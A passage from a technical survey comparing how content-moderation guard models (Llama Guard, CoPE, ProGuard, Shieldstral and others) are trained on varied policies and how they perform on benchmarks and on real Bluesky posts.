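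The order of the rules also mattered. Rearranging them shouldn't affect any verdict, but it lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. Training on many policies evidently doesn't make a model robust to changes in how a prompt presents them, so a training set needs to vary both the policies and their presentation. Li and colleagues built 40,000 training examples for their own guard model, aiming never to show it the same list of policies twice.

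*UniGuard* (2026) directly tested the effect of adding policies to an existing training set. It used policies from the training portion of the PolicyGuardBench benchmark to generate extra data for a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model. The model's score on the benchmark's test portion rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it improved only slightly on two other benchmarks, including DynaGuard's. The added policies came from the same domain as the test where they helped most, so a platform that expects its rules to change in unfamiliar ways should test a guard model on policies from a different source than its training policies.

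## Training with the policy in the prompt, from Llama Guard to Shieldstral

Changing the policy between training examples goes back at least to Meta's first guard model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) put a list of six harm categories in the classifier's prompt and varied it so that a model that ignored the list would get some labels wrong. They collected 13,997 prompts with chatbot replies and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of them. Meta's red team, which tries to provoke harmful output from models, labelled every prompt and every reply.

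Each input contains the numbered categories with their descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, and the answer format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply violates category 3, criminal planning.

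Inan and colleagues altered the list in three ways:

1. They removed a random number of categories that the conversation didn't violate and kept the label.
2. They removed every category that the conversation did violate and changed the label to "safe". If criminal planning isn't on the list, the reply about the tiger is safe.
3. They shuffled the numbers, so criminal planning might be category 3 in one example and category 1 in another.

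Llama Guard's training varies the policy in the prompt in two ways. The first removes some of the categories that an example doesn't violate and keeps the label. The second removes every category that the example violates and changes the label to "safe". A model that has only learned that advice to steal is unsafe will get such an example wrong when the theft category is gone, so this training discourages the model from ignoring the policy, as it could if the policy never changed. The first change is also needed because otherwise the model could use a short list of categories as a sign that the label is "safe". Li and colleagues later used the second kind of deletion to test guard models.

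The alterations didn't change the category descriptions, though, so a model could get every altered example right by looking for a category's name, such as "criminal planning", without reading what the category covers. Some categories also had few examples, with only 89 prompts about self-harm. Inan and colleagues don't report a version trained without the alterations, so it is unclear how much the alterations helped.

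### Adapting Llama Guard to a new taxonomy

The team tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation set, which follows a different taxonomy. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| The same, with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 |

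Switching from the wrong taxonomy to the right one in Llama Guard's prompt raised its score by only 0.010. Inan and colleagues see a high degree of adaptability in these results, but the two taxonomies cover much of the same content, so this is a weak test of whether a model uses the taxonomy in its prompt. Scores were lower when the team asked about one category at a time, partly because Meta's taxonomy doesn't separate hate from violence as OpenAI's does.

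On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.626 with the dataset's definitions in the prompt, and OpenAI's service scored 0.588. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its own test set.

Further fine-tuning worked better. After training on 20% of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. So labels collected under one policy can reduce the number of labels needed for another. Part of this reduction may come from Llama Guard having already learned the answer format, because Llama 2 gave only malformed answers before fine-tuning.

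### Policies that contradict one another

For CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues varied the definitions of the categories too. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, then major variations ranging from very permissive to very strict, for a total of five policies per harm. For some harms, they also made three to five minor variations of each policy, for example by removing one group from the list of those protected against hate speech. The same post could then have opposite labels under two almost identically worded policies.

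This only works if each policy gives a clear answer. If the policy just bans "offensive content", a model can guess the label from general ideas of what is offensive. To find unclear passages, the researchers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and had a GPT-4-based tool label the same posts under both wordings. They read only the small share of posts where the labels differed, corrected the labels and clarified the policy, and repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

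Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy variations it had not seen. Its F1 on hate speech was 91, compared with 87 for GPT-4o and 74 for Llama Guard 3. CoPE's lowest F1 was 73, on harassment.

The held-out policies were chosen at random from the same families as the training policies, so some may differ from a training policy by a single clause. That is a good test of whether the model responds to small edits, but a policy by another author could be harder. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from outside the project, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84, while Llama Guard 3 scored 83 and ShieldGemma 82, so CoPE's advantage over models with fixed taxonomies nearly disappeared. The paper doesn't report scores for CoPE's base model, Gemma 2, so the effect of the contradictory training is unknown.

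*SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar approach for text and images. Its default taxonomy has more than 80 types of risk, but an operator can instead use a subset, narrow or broaden a rule, or supply new rules. The training data includes altered policies with labels changed to match.

### ProGuard and Roblox Guard

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) extended Meta's alterations of the taxonomy to about 87,000 texts, images and text-image pairs. Each training example got its own version of the taxonomy, with one or two levels of categories, shuffled category numbers and some categories removed. They trained the model with RL alone, without SFT.

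If the list of categories omits the one that the content violates, ProGuard is trained to report that the risk is outside the list and suggest a name for it, while Llama Guard is trained to answer "safe". ProGuard's response is useful for discovering new kinds of harm, but Llama Guard's suits a platform that deliberately removes gambling from its policy because it wants gambling posts to pass.

When the researchers removed half the categories from each of seven test sets' taxonomies, ProGuard's 7-billion-parameter version recognised out-of-list risks with an average F1 of 62, against 43 for GPT-4o mini and 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At choosing the right category from a complete list, ProGuard beat Gemini on all three test sets that used ProGuard's own taxonomy, for example by 77.0% to 71.2% on text. It trailed Gemini on all four that used other taxonomies, for example scoring 49.0% to Gemini's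 63.2% on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. Reshuffling one taxonomy evidently prepares a model less well for other taxonomies than training on several might.

Roblox trained a model on several taxonomies. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 384,233 examples. The examples came from three public datasets, each with its original taxonomy, and from synthetic conversations based on Roblox's own policy. Many examples include written reasons. They also varied the order in which the model gives the reason, label and category, which they call input inversion.

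They report that the model generalises to unseen taxonomies, citing its F1 of 79.6 on a new test with Roblox's fine-grained categories, where GPT-4o scored 66.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5. But the synthetic training data came from a document that contained all of those categories and their definitions, so the taxonomy wasn't new to the model. A version trained on three other taxonomies, without the synthetic data, comes closer to testing the claim. It scored 20.3, so that training did not teach it to apply Roblox's taxonomy.

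The other ingredients made less difference. Across the 13 tests, removing the reasons lowered F1 by an average of about one point, and removing input inversion lowered it by slightly less. Removing either one improved the model's performance on Roblox's own test.

### Shieldstral's instructions and questions

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, is the most elaborate of these attempts. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets, 4.4 million were generated contrastive texts and 4.5 million included images. Every example has an instruction, a yes/no question and a document. This format removes the need for a common taxonomy, because a dataset with 14 categories and one with a single "toxic" label can both be converted to yes/no questions.

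The datasets also differ in strictness, so Mistral wrote a separate set of instructions for each. Datasets of jailbreak attempts get instructions to flag borderline cases, general safety data gets a moderate standard, and data on the quality of chatbot replies gets a lenient one. If a strict and a lenient dataset label similar posts differently, the separate instructions let the model learn both labels instead of a compromise between them.

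However, the instruction's strictness doesn't vary within a dataset. The same jailbreak attempt is rarely if ever labelled "yes" under a strict instruction and "no" under a lenient one. The model could therefore learn to be strict with anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the instruction. Mistral advises operators to set their tolerance for borderline content in the instruction, but *Shieldstral* includes no test that varies the strictness for the same content.

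Mistral had a language model paraphrase the instructions and gave each example a random version. The questions and the labels that separate the user's words from the chatbot's also vary. For images, the team generated about 2,000 questions from 14 categories. Around 30% are reversed, such as whether an image is safe from violence, so the model can't learn that "yes" always means a violation.

The team then pairs each document with several questions. A post that threatens children might get three questions with the answer "yes": whether it is unsafe, whether it promotes violence and whether it promotes violence towards children. Other questions, about harms or groups that don't appear in the post, have the answer "no". Many more categories are absent than present, so the team balances the answers by duplicating the "yes" examples with new wording. The 54.1 million examples therefore contain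 far fewer distinct documents.

Before training, the team uses a language model to check the public labels and removes items where the model disagrees with the label. As usual with this kind of filtering, this risks removing hard items.

### A contrastive set built by hand

Pairing existing posts with other questions mostly teaches broad distinctions, such as violence versus spam. To teach finer ones, Mistral arranged 73 categories in a hierarchy and gave a language model a harmless text, a target category and a similar sibling category. In one call, the model rewrote the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and wrote a question about each category.

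For example, if the sibling categories are theft and vandalism, the original might be a harmless sentence about a neighbour who leaves his new bike outside a shop every morning. One rewrite adds that the bike is never locked, so the reader should take it and sell it. Another tells the reader to slash the tyres.

| Text | Does it encourage theft? | Does it encourage vandalism? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless original | No | No |
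| "Take it and sell it" | Yes | No |
| "Slash the tyres" | No | Yes |

A model that detects only whether a text is unsafe can handle the first row. In the second and third rows, it must give the same score to both questions even though their labels are opposite, so it gets only half of those four answers right, no matter how accurately it detects unsafe text.

Adding up separate cues from the text and the question doesn't work either. Suppose the logit for "yes" is the sum of one number for the text and one for the question. Call the numbers t₁ and t₂ for the two rewrites and q₁ and q₂ for the two questions. The correct answers require

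t₁ + q₁ > 0 and t₂ + q₂ > 0, but t₁ + q₂ < 0 and t₂ + q₁ < 0

The first two sums add up to t₁ + t₂ + q₁ + q₂, so this total must be positive. The other two add up to the same total, so it must also be negative. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the model has to relate the question to the text.

The team uses the hierarchy to create extra examples without further labelling. A text that encourages theft also encourages crime in general, so it also pairs the text with the broader question and the answer "yes".

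The labels are right only if the siblings don't overlap. If the first rewrite had included advice to cut the bike's lock, it would have encouraged both theft and damage to property, but the method would still have labelled the vandalism question "no". Mistral's evaluation example has this problem. It treats kidnapping as a sibling of physical violence and gives a kidnapping text the label "no" for a question about any deliberate physical harm, a label many people would dispute.

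### Results on standard tests

On standard text tests, Shieldstral's average F1 was 84.9, the same as that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model's documentation, gives scores for 15 of these tests. Their averages show how close the leading models are:

| | Parameters | Average F1, 15 text tests |
|---|---|---|
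| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 85.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 84.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 4 billion | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 68.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 53.6 |

Shieldstral matches the others at this size with a single output token, which is an advantage for a platform with heavy traffic. The advantage shrinks if the platform wants a separate verdict on each of 20 policies, because Shieldstral answers one question per call. Mistral suggests listing all the categories in the instruction and asking whether the content is unsafe, but the answer then doesn't identify which policy the content violates.

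Some baselines may have scored low because of how Mistral ran them. Mistral reports an F1 of 46.0 for ShieldGemma on the prompts in WildGuard's test set, while Nandwana and colleagues report 88.1 for a ShieldGemma model on WildGuard prompts. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5, and a different threshold or policy text could account for much of this gap.

Shieldstral is weaker in some languages. On prompts in two multilingual benchmarks, it scored 91.4 in English, 77.9 in Arabic and 55.5 in Indonesian. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.5 in Indonesian.

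On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8, compared with 77.6 for the next-best model, the 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard. It led by about nine points on two of them, VLGuard and UnsafeBench. On the third, LlavaGuard's test, it scored 72.0, barely ahead of OmniGuard and well behind LlavaGuard's own model, which scored 81.4.

*Introducing Shieldstral*, Mistral AI's announcement of the model, describes its score as calibrated. The published results cover accuracy, precision, recall and F1, none of which measures calibration. Duplicating the "yes" examples also changes the share of violations in the training data, so a platform would need to check the scores on its own traffic before treating them as probabilities.

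### What the generated data added

Mistral's main ablation uses a validation set with contrastive texts in categories that differ from the training categories. Before safety training, the base model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers must be "yes". That makes it possible to calculate how often each version wrongly flagged a text that didn't match the question:

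| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Non-matching texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0 | 90.8 | 61.1 | 8% |
| Public and generated data | 95.0 | 75.9 | 84.4 | 50% |
| Final merged model | 85.7 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 12% |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 62 | 77 | 100% |

Some of the 23-point rise in F1 from the generated data, which Mistral presents as better generalisation to new policies, came from flagging more texts of every kind. The model found twice as many violations, but it also flagged half of the texts that violated only the sibling category, the cases that contrastive training is meant to teach. A program that flags every text would have had a higher F1 than the model trained on public data, although that model was clearly better at telling the categories apart.

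The final model does this much better. Mistral made it by merging the weights of three models, giving 60% to the one trained on all the data, 30% to the one trained only on public data and 10% to a general instruction-following model. Merging the model trained on all the data with just the general model raised its F1 only from 84.4 to 84.6, so most of the improvement came from adding the model trained only on public data.

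One possible reason is that the first model flagged too much and the second too little, so the mixture ended up with a better threshold. Adjusting the first model's threshold might have had a similar effect. Mistral doesn't report the area under the precision-recall curve, which would have helped settle this because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Adding the generated data reduced performance on ordinary content only slightly. On validation data from Aegis 2.0, F1 was 88.5 with public data only, 87.1 with the generated data added and 88.0 after merging. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave almost the same results.

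The 4.4 million generated examples helped, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from their contrastive design and how much from having more data that resembles the test. Mistral ran no experiment without the strictness instructions, the paraphrases or the non-matching questions, and didn't train on the same number of generated texts without the sibling questions.

### Testing the 91.3 on new categories

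On Mistral's separate test of adaptability, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3, second to gpt-oss-safeguard at 94.1. Mistral took several precautions against memorisation. It designed the test's 52 categories independently of the training taxonomy, with different names and boundaries. For example, 15 categories of hate and harassment in the training taxonomy correspond to four in the test. Different language models wrote and checked the texts, starting from different harmless originals. People wrote one fixed question for each category.

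The test also differs from training in what it varies. Training mostly asks different questions about the same text (a row of the theft and vandalism table), while the test asks the same question about different texts (a column). In training, the same call produces the text and both questions, so the matching question might echo the text's wording, and the model could have used that overlap as a shortcut. Keeping the question fixed in the test rules this out.

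But the test texts still come from the same kind of rewriting. A language model receives a harmless text, a target category and a sibling category, and writes one version of the text for each category. The prompt for the sibling version forbids any terms related to the target. A classifier can therefore do well by checking whether the text contains anything related to the category it is asked about. That would fail on a news report about a stabbing or a refusal to help with one, because both mention violence without promoting it. Another language model labels the texts and discards those where its label differs from the intended one, which probably removes many borderline cases.

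The final version of Shieldstral scored 88.7 on the validation set, which came from the same models that wrote its training data, and 91.3 on the test set, which came from other models. If Shieldstral had merely learned the style of the models that wrote its training data, it should have scored lower on the test set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the result is still decent evidence against the narrowest version of the concern.

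Models with a fixed taxonomy did poorly, as expected from the hand-built example. If half the texts match the question and the rest violate a sibling category, flagging every text gives an F1 of 67. Qwen3Guard scored 62.6 on physical harm, 66.2 on sexual abuse, 67.5 on hate and 70.8 on property crime. It could not use the question, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it applies its own policy.

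ShieldGemma is a more informative comparison because it does read a policy. It beat Shieldstral on at least five of the test's twelve broad groups, including health harm (91.6 against 85.1) and cybercrime (97.2 against 95.4), even though Google released it in 2024 and trained it on only six categories. It did badly on a few categories, such as erotic content, where it scored 39.2 and Shieldstral scored 94.2. Shieldstral is more consistent, but a high score on most of this test evidently doesn't require Mistral's training method.

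The categories are also partly familiar. Ten of the twelve groups have a counterpart in the training taxonomy, and many of the names are self-explanatory. Shieldstral scored 92.2 on espionage and 95.3 on terrorism, but only 74.4 on "state security", the category that contains both. It seems to do better when the question names a specific harm.

The test also leaves out policies with exceptions, such as one that bans insults but allows them when they are about a player's performance. Its questions only ask whether a text contains a certain harm. The score of 91.3 is good evidence that Shieldstral can tell related harms apart when the question names them. The policy shift score that Song and colleagues use is better suited to testing policies that define the same harm differently.

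## Fine-tuned classifiers on a real platform's posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested models on real posts from Bluesky. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts, including images, which the researchers labelled by hand under Bluesky's policy. Bluesky's posts and moderation labels are public, so the researchers could also score the platform's own system. Many other tests of guard models use chatbot prompts and replies, and Mistral's adaptability test uses texts that a language model wrote to fit a category.

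### How the researchers chose and labelled the posts

The benchmark consists of four sets of 1,000 posts:

| Set | Source | Judged unsafe | Initial disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All posts, an equal number from each month from March to December 2025 | 2.7% | 31 |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 163 |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 120 |
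| Safe | Verified accounts of news media, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% | 0 |

For the near-moderated set, the team converted 40 million posts to vectors and, for each moderated post, took the closest one that Bluesky hadn't labelled. Over a third of these were violations that the platform had missed. Because the search selected posts that resembled moderated ones, this share isn't Bluesky's general error rate.

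A post is "unsafe" here if it needs one of Bluesky's labels. Bluesky allows consensual adult content if it carries a label, so the violations include non-sexual nudity and rudeness as well as threats.

Two researchers judged each post independently, using Bluesky's definitions and a list of decision rules they had written after a trial on 100 posts. A third researcher settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve. The kappa of 0.813 is for all four sets combined. On the random posts, the first two researchers disagreed about more posts than they finally judged unsafe, so kappa there can't have been much above 0.6.

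None of the labellers was a professional moderator, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' reading of the policy.

### Guard models and general models on random posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, and compared each with a general model from the same company. The published scores for the random set fit 24 violations among 988 posts, slightly fewer than the 2.7% in the first table implies. The counts below follow from those scores:

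| | Violations found (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

Of the two guard models, Llama Guard 4 misses half of the violations even with the right policy. Shieldstral finds 96% of them but flags 34% of all posts, so about 14 of every 15 of its flags are wrong.

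Bluesky's system makes the opposite trade-off, flagging no harmless posts but missing 21 of the 24 violations. Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The system sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier with 54 heads, and applies fixed thresholds to the scores, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Such high thresholds would help explain both the missed violations and the lack of false positives.

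The set has only 24 violations, so one post changes recall by four percentage points. But Llama Guard 4 also had low recall on the other sets, which contain far more violations. With Bluesky's policy, it found 61% of the violations among the moderated posts and 52% among the near-moderated ones, while Llama 4 found 96% and 93%. Shieldstral over-flags, and the 964 harmless posts are enough to measure this well. On the moderated posts, most of which are unsafe, Shieldstral had the same F1 as the Mistral model, 0.91.

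### Whether safety training is to blame

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a fixed safety taxonomy limits how well prompting can adapt a model to a platform's policy. Llama Guard 4 adapted poorly in their tests, but the tests don't isolate the cause.

The run with Llama Guard 4's own taxonomy provides little evidence of how well the model adapts to a new policy. That taxonomy has no category for rudeness or non-sexual nudity, so a model that follows its training will miss such posts. It does include elections and specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which may partly explain why the model flagged 15% of the safe posts, some of which came from news and government accounts. With Bluesky's policy, this fell to 4.5%. The model evidently used some of the new policy, but it still often passed targeted insults that should have been labelled as rude under that policy.

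Meta built Llama Guard 4 from the pretrained version of Llama 4 Scout, before any training to follow instructions, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which reproduces Meta's documentation. Each of Scout's expert layers has one shared block of weights and sixteen others, and a router chooses among the sixteen for each token. Meta deleted the sixteen blocks and the router, leaving a model of 12 billion parameters, and then trained it to judge prompts and replies. The researchers are therefore only partly right to describe Scout as Llama Guard 4's base model.

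The comparison model kept all its weights and had general instruction training. Its advantage could come from either of these, or from its lack of safety training. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the reduced model general instruction training, or give the full Scout the same safety training, and test the result on the same posts.

Llama Guard 4 was also working outside its intended use. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a filter for chatbot prompts and responses, optimised for English and not designed to classify images alone. Six of Bluesky's nine labels mainly concern images. But Meta also tells developers that they can replace the default categories with their own, so a platform might reasonably try what Majumdar and colleagues tried. (They gave the model the label definitions and detailed rules but left out the community guidelines, which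 probably made little difference, since the detailed rules helped the general models more.)

#### Ten questions for every post

Shieldstral was also compared with a much larger model. *Shieldstral* describes a guard model that Mistral built on a 3-billion-parameter version of Ministral, while the only general Mistral models that Majumdar and colleagues list have 24 billion parameters. They call the larger model Shieldstral's base model, but their result shows that a small guard model did worse than a general model eight times its size. The chat version of the same small Ministral would have been a fairer comparison.

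The way the researchers presented the policy to Shieldstral probably also raised its false-positive rate. They asked it ten yes/no questions about each post, one for each of the nine labels and one for anything else unsafe, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. The general models chose one label in a single call and were told to use "other" only as a last resort.

When a classifier flags a post for a "yes" to any of ten questions, a modest error rate on each question is enough to produce a very poor result overall. If it wrongly answers "yes" to each question for 4% of harmless posts, and the errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, of them. Shieldstral flagged 33%. Its errors were probably not independent, so its error rate per question was probably higher than 4%.

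Each question also came with the full policy in the instruction field, including the definitions of the other labels. In the example in Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0*, that field holds two short sentences, far less text than a 3,000-word policy. Asking a single question about all the categories, as Mistral suggests, would have avoided the ten chances for error, but Majumdar and colleagues don't report trying it.

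They also kept the default threshold, although Mistral AI advertises a continuous score so that users can choose their own. A higher threshold would reduce over-flagging, but if Shieldstral still found 20 of the 24 violations, three fewer than at the default threshold, it would have to cut its false alarms from 315 to about 70 to match the Mistral model's F1. The benchmark results don't show whether its scores rank the posts well enough for that.

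#### Guard models on the content they were built for

On chatbot conversations, guard models do much better. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 specialised and general systems, though not all of them on every task. For content moderation, they used 1,400 prompts and 1,300 prompts with replies, covering harms such as weapons, self-harm and hate speech. These are some of the best results, with the response time for a single item:

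| | Harmful items found | Harmless items flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Prompts: gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Prompts: Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s |
| Replies: Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
| Replies: GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| Replies: Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |

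The best guard models matched the best general ones in detection, and the typical guard model was about five times as fast. Part of the speed advantage exists because the times for models run locally leave out network delays. Among models the team reached over the internet, guard models were still about three times as fast.

This fits the idea that Llama Guard 4 did poorly on Bluesky partly because posts differ from the conversations it was trained on. But BELLS-O is also an easier test, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content and didn't ask models to apply any particular platform's policy. Each set has only 300 harmless items, so a model that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 1% on similar content.

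The missing comparison on Bluesky is more interesting because Ministral, the small general model closest to Shieldstral, did well on prompts. With instructions alone, it came within about two points of the best guard model. Its score may be slightly inflated because another Mistral model wrote some of the harmful test prompts. After Ministral scored suspiciously well in an early run, Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those prompts. Ministral's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

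Neither study tested a classifier trained on the platform's own decisions, though learning those decisions is the usual reason to fine-tune. Majumdar and colleagues collected 11.9 million of Bluesky's labels but used them only to select posts and to provide examples in prompts. The labels are imperfect training data, since about one in six of the moderated posts looked safe to the researchers and many unlabelled posts were violations. Still, testing a model trained on them against corrected labels would be better evidence about fine-tuning for a platform than testing an off-the-shelf guard model.

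### What a written policy achieves without training

Without any fine-tuning for moderation, the best models did considerably better than either guard model on the random posts:

| | Violations found (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |

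Gemini and Gemma found the same number of violations, and Gemini scored higher only because it raised nine fewer false alarms. An F1 of 0.60 here meant that a third of the violations were missed and nearly half of the flags were wrong, which is too unreliable for removing posts automatically. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

The shortest policy prompt contained only the labels and a one-sentence description of each. Adding Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind the labels, helped some models. Adding detailed rules helped all of them, raising F1 by up to 25% and roughly halving the share of posts flagged. One rule, for example, allows crude language that expresses frustration at a situation and doesn't attack anyone.

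The researchers had Claude Sonnet draft most of these detailed rules from Hive's documentation and took others from Bluesky's transparency report, so they aren't rules Bluesky wrote for its moderators. The labellers' own guidelines also treated strong language as safe if it had no target. Some of the gain may therefore come from telling the models how these particular labellers decided. A platform would want to tell models how its own moderators decide, but here that possibility makes the improvement less certain evidence of how well the models apply Bluesky's policy as Bluesky understands it.

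Detailed rules didn't settle every case. Gemma classified the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" as a threat, while Qwen accepted it as a political opinion, and both quoted the policy in support. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such disagreements on the moderated posts, their own agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). The platform has to decide how it wants these posts classified before more training or a longer prompt can make a model agree with it.

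The longer policy slowed Gemma from about 61 to 49 posts with text and an image a minute on one data-centre chip. Bluesky averaged about 2,600 posts a minute during the study, so around 50 such chips could handle the average load, but busy periods would require more. Running Gemini on the benchmark cost $48 with the labels and rules alone and $41 with the full policy, because the model wrote less reasoning when it also had the guidelines.

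### Past decisions in the prompt

A platform that has labelled posts but doesn't want to train a model can put some of those posts and their labels in a prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with ten posts for each of Bluesky's nine labels, plus ten safe posts. The prompt also described the labels but left out the detailed rules.

They chose the examples in three ways. Random examples came from anywhere in the collection. Prototypical examples were the posts closest to the average vector for their label. Contextual examples were the ones most similar to the post under review.

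Prototypical examples worked best. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy, and GPT-5.6's was 0.42. Gemma found 22 of the 24 violations, six more than with the policy, but wrongly flagged 48 posts, up from 22, so its F1 fell to 0.47.

The examples were expensive because they included many images. They raised the cost of the benchmark from $41 to $113 for Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 for GPT-5.6, and they slowed Gemma to about ten posts a minute. For this dataset, a platform would do better to write down its rules than to illustrate them with examples.

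Contextual examples, the precedents closest to the case, did worst. With them, ten models flagged an average of 29% of the harmless random posts, compared with 17% with random examples and 14% with prototypical ones. Many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness.

The choice of safe examples may explain this. They all came from the accounts of organisations, which rarely write like ordinary users. For an angry but harmless post about politics, the prompt would therefore include the most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, but the most similar safe example might be a press release. The prompt would contain no angry language that Bluesky allowed. The obvious addition would be harmless posts that resemble violations, as in contrastive training, but the researchers didn't test this.

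#### Retrieving rules instead of posts

In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) report much more success with retrieval at the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech. Their system moderates content for language models and sorts it into a taxonomy whose three levels contain 16, 64 and 94 categories.

They first used about 300,000 labelled examples to produce 105,000 short rules, which the system retrieves instead of the old cases themselves. Each rule describes when it applies, a mistake models often make and the correct decision, and some include an example. For every new item, the system searches the rules by meaning and by keyword, ranks the results and puts the best ten in the prompt.

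They tested this with Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning it, on 934 risky and 566 harmless items. Exact accuracy requires the model to choose the right category at every level that applies:

| Added to the prompt | Exact accuracy | Risky items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | 95.7% | 6.4% | 0.29 s |
| Random rules | 57.0% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 0.29 s |
| A short summary, the same for every item | 69.4% | 94.7% | 5.2% | 0.30 s |
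| Ten retrieved rules | 82.1% | 98.8% | 7.1% | 0.58 s |

All versions had the full taxonomy in the prompt. Most of the rise from 46.7% to 82.1% comes from naming the category correctly. The model already flagged 95.7% of the risky items without any rules, and retrieval raised this by three points while slightly increasing over-flagging. Retrieval would help a platform that needs exact categories, for instance to send self-harm and fraud to different teams, much more than one that only needs to know whether to flag an item.

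The summary achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement, with almost no delay and fewer false alarms than the prompt without rules. It is fast because it never changes, so the server can process it once and reuse the result. Without that reuse, the summary took 4.9 seconds per item and retrieval took 1.5 seconds.

Accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved rule to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty, perhaps because the later rules were less relevant. Retrieval also helped stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy rose from 67.6% with no rules to 90.4% with ten, so the rules contain information about the company's categories that a more capable model can't infer without them.

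Sun and Zhang didn't compare retrieval with fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same 300,000 examples. With that many labels, a fine-tuned model might match retrieval's 82.1% without doubling the response time. The researchers removed duplicates, but the test items still resemble the material behind the rules, so it is unclear how well retrieval would work on a new kind of violation.

Retrieval is easier to update, at least in principle. If the company changes its gambling policy, it can edit the relevant rules the same day without retraining a model. But it would have to find every rule among the 105,000 that reflects the old policy, and the study doesn't cover how to maintain the collection.

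## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared at Meta

Sun and Zhang had 300,000 labelled examples, far more than most teams have when a policy is new. At Meta, trained reviewers produce only a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues report that the labels often need several rounds of review and correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes months and costs at least ten times as much.

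Their study, published in December 2025, examines whether RL can produce a good classifier from the few hundred labels a team starts with. The researchers used three moderation tasks from Meta's production data, which they call Task1, Task2 and Task3.

### How GRPO trains a classifier

SFT needs finished answers to copy, including any reasons the model should learn to give. RL only needs a way to score answers that the model writes itself. Meta used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each post, the method has four steps:

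1. The model reads the instruction, the policy and the post, and writes several answers, each with its own reasons and label. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Software gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one.
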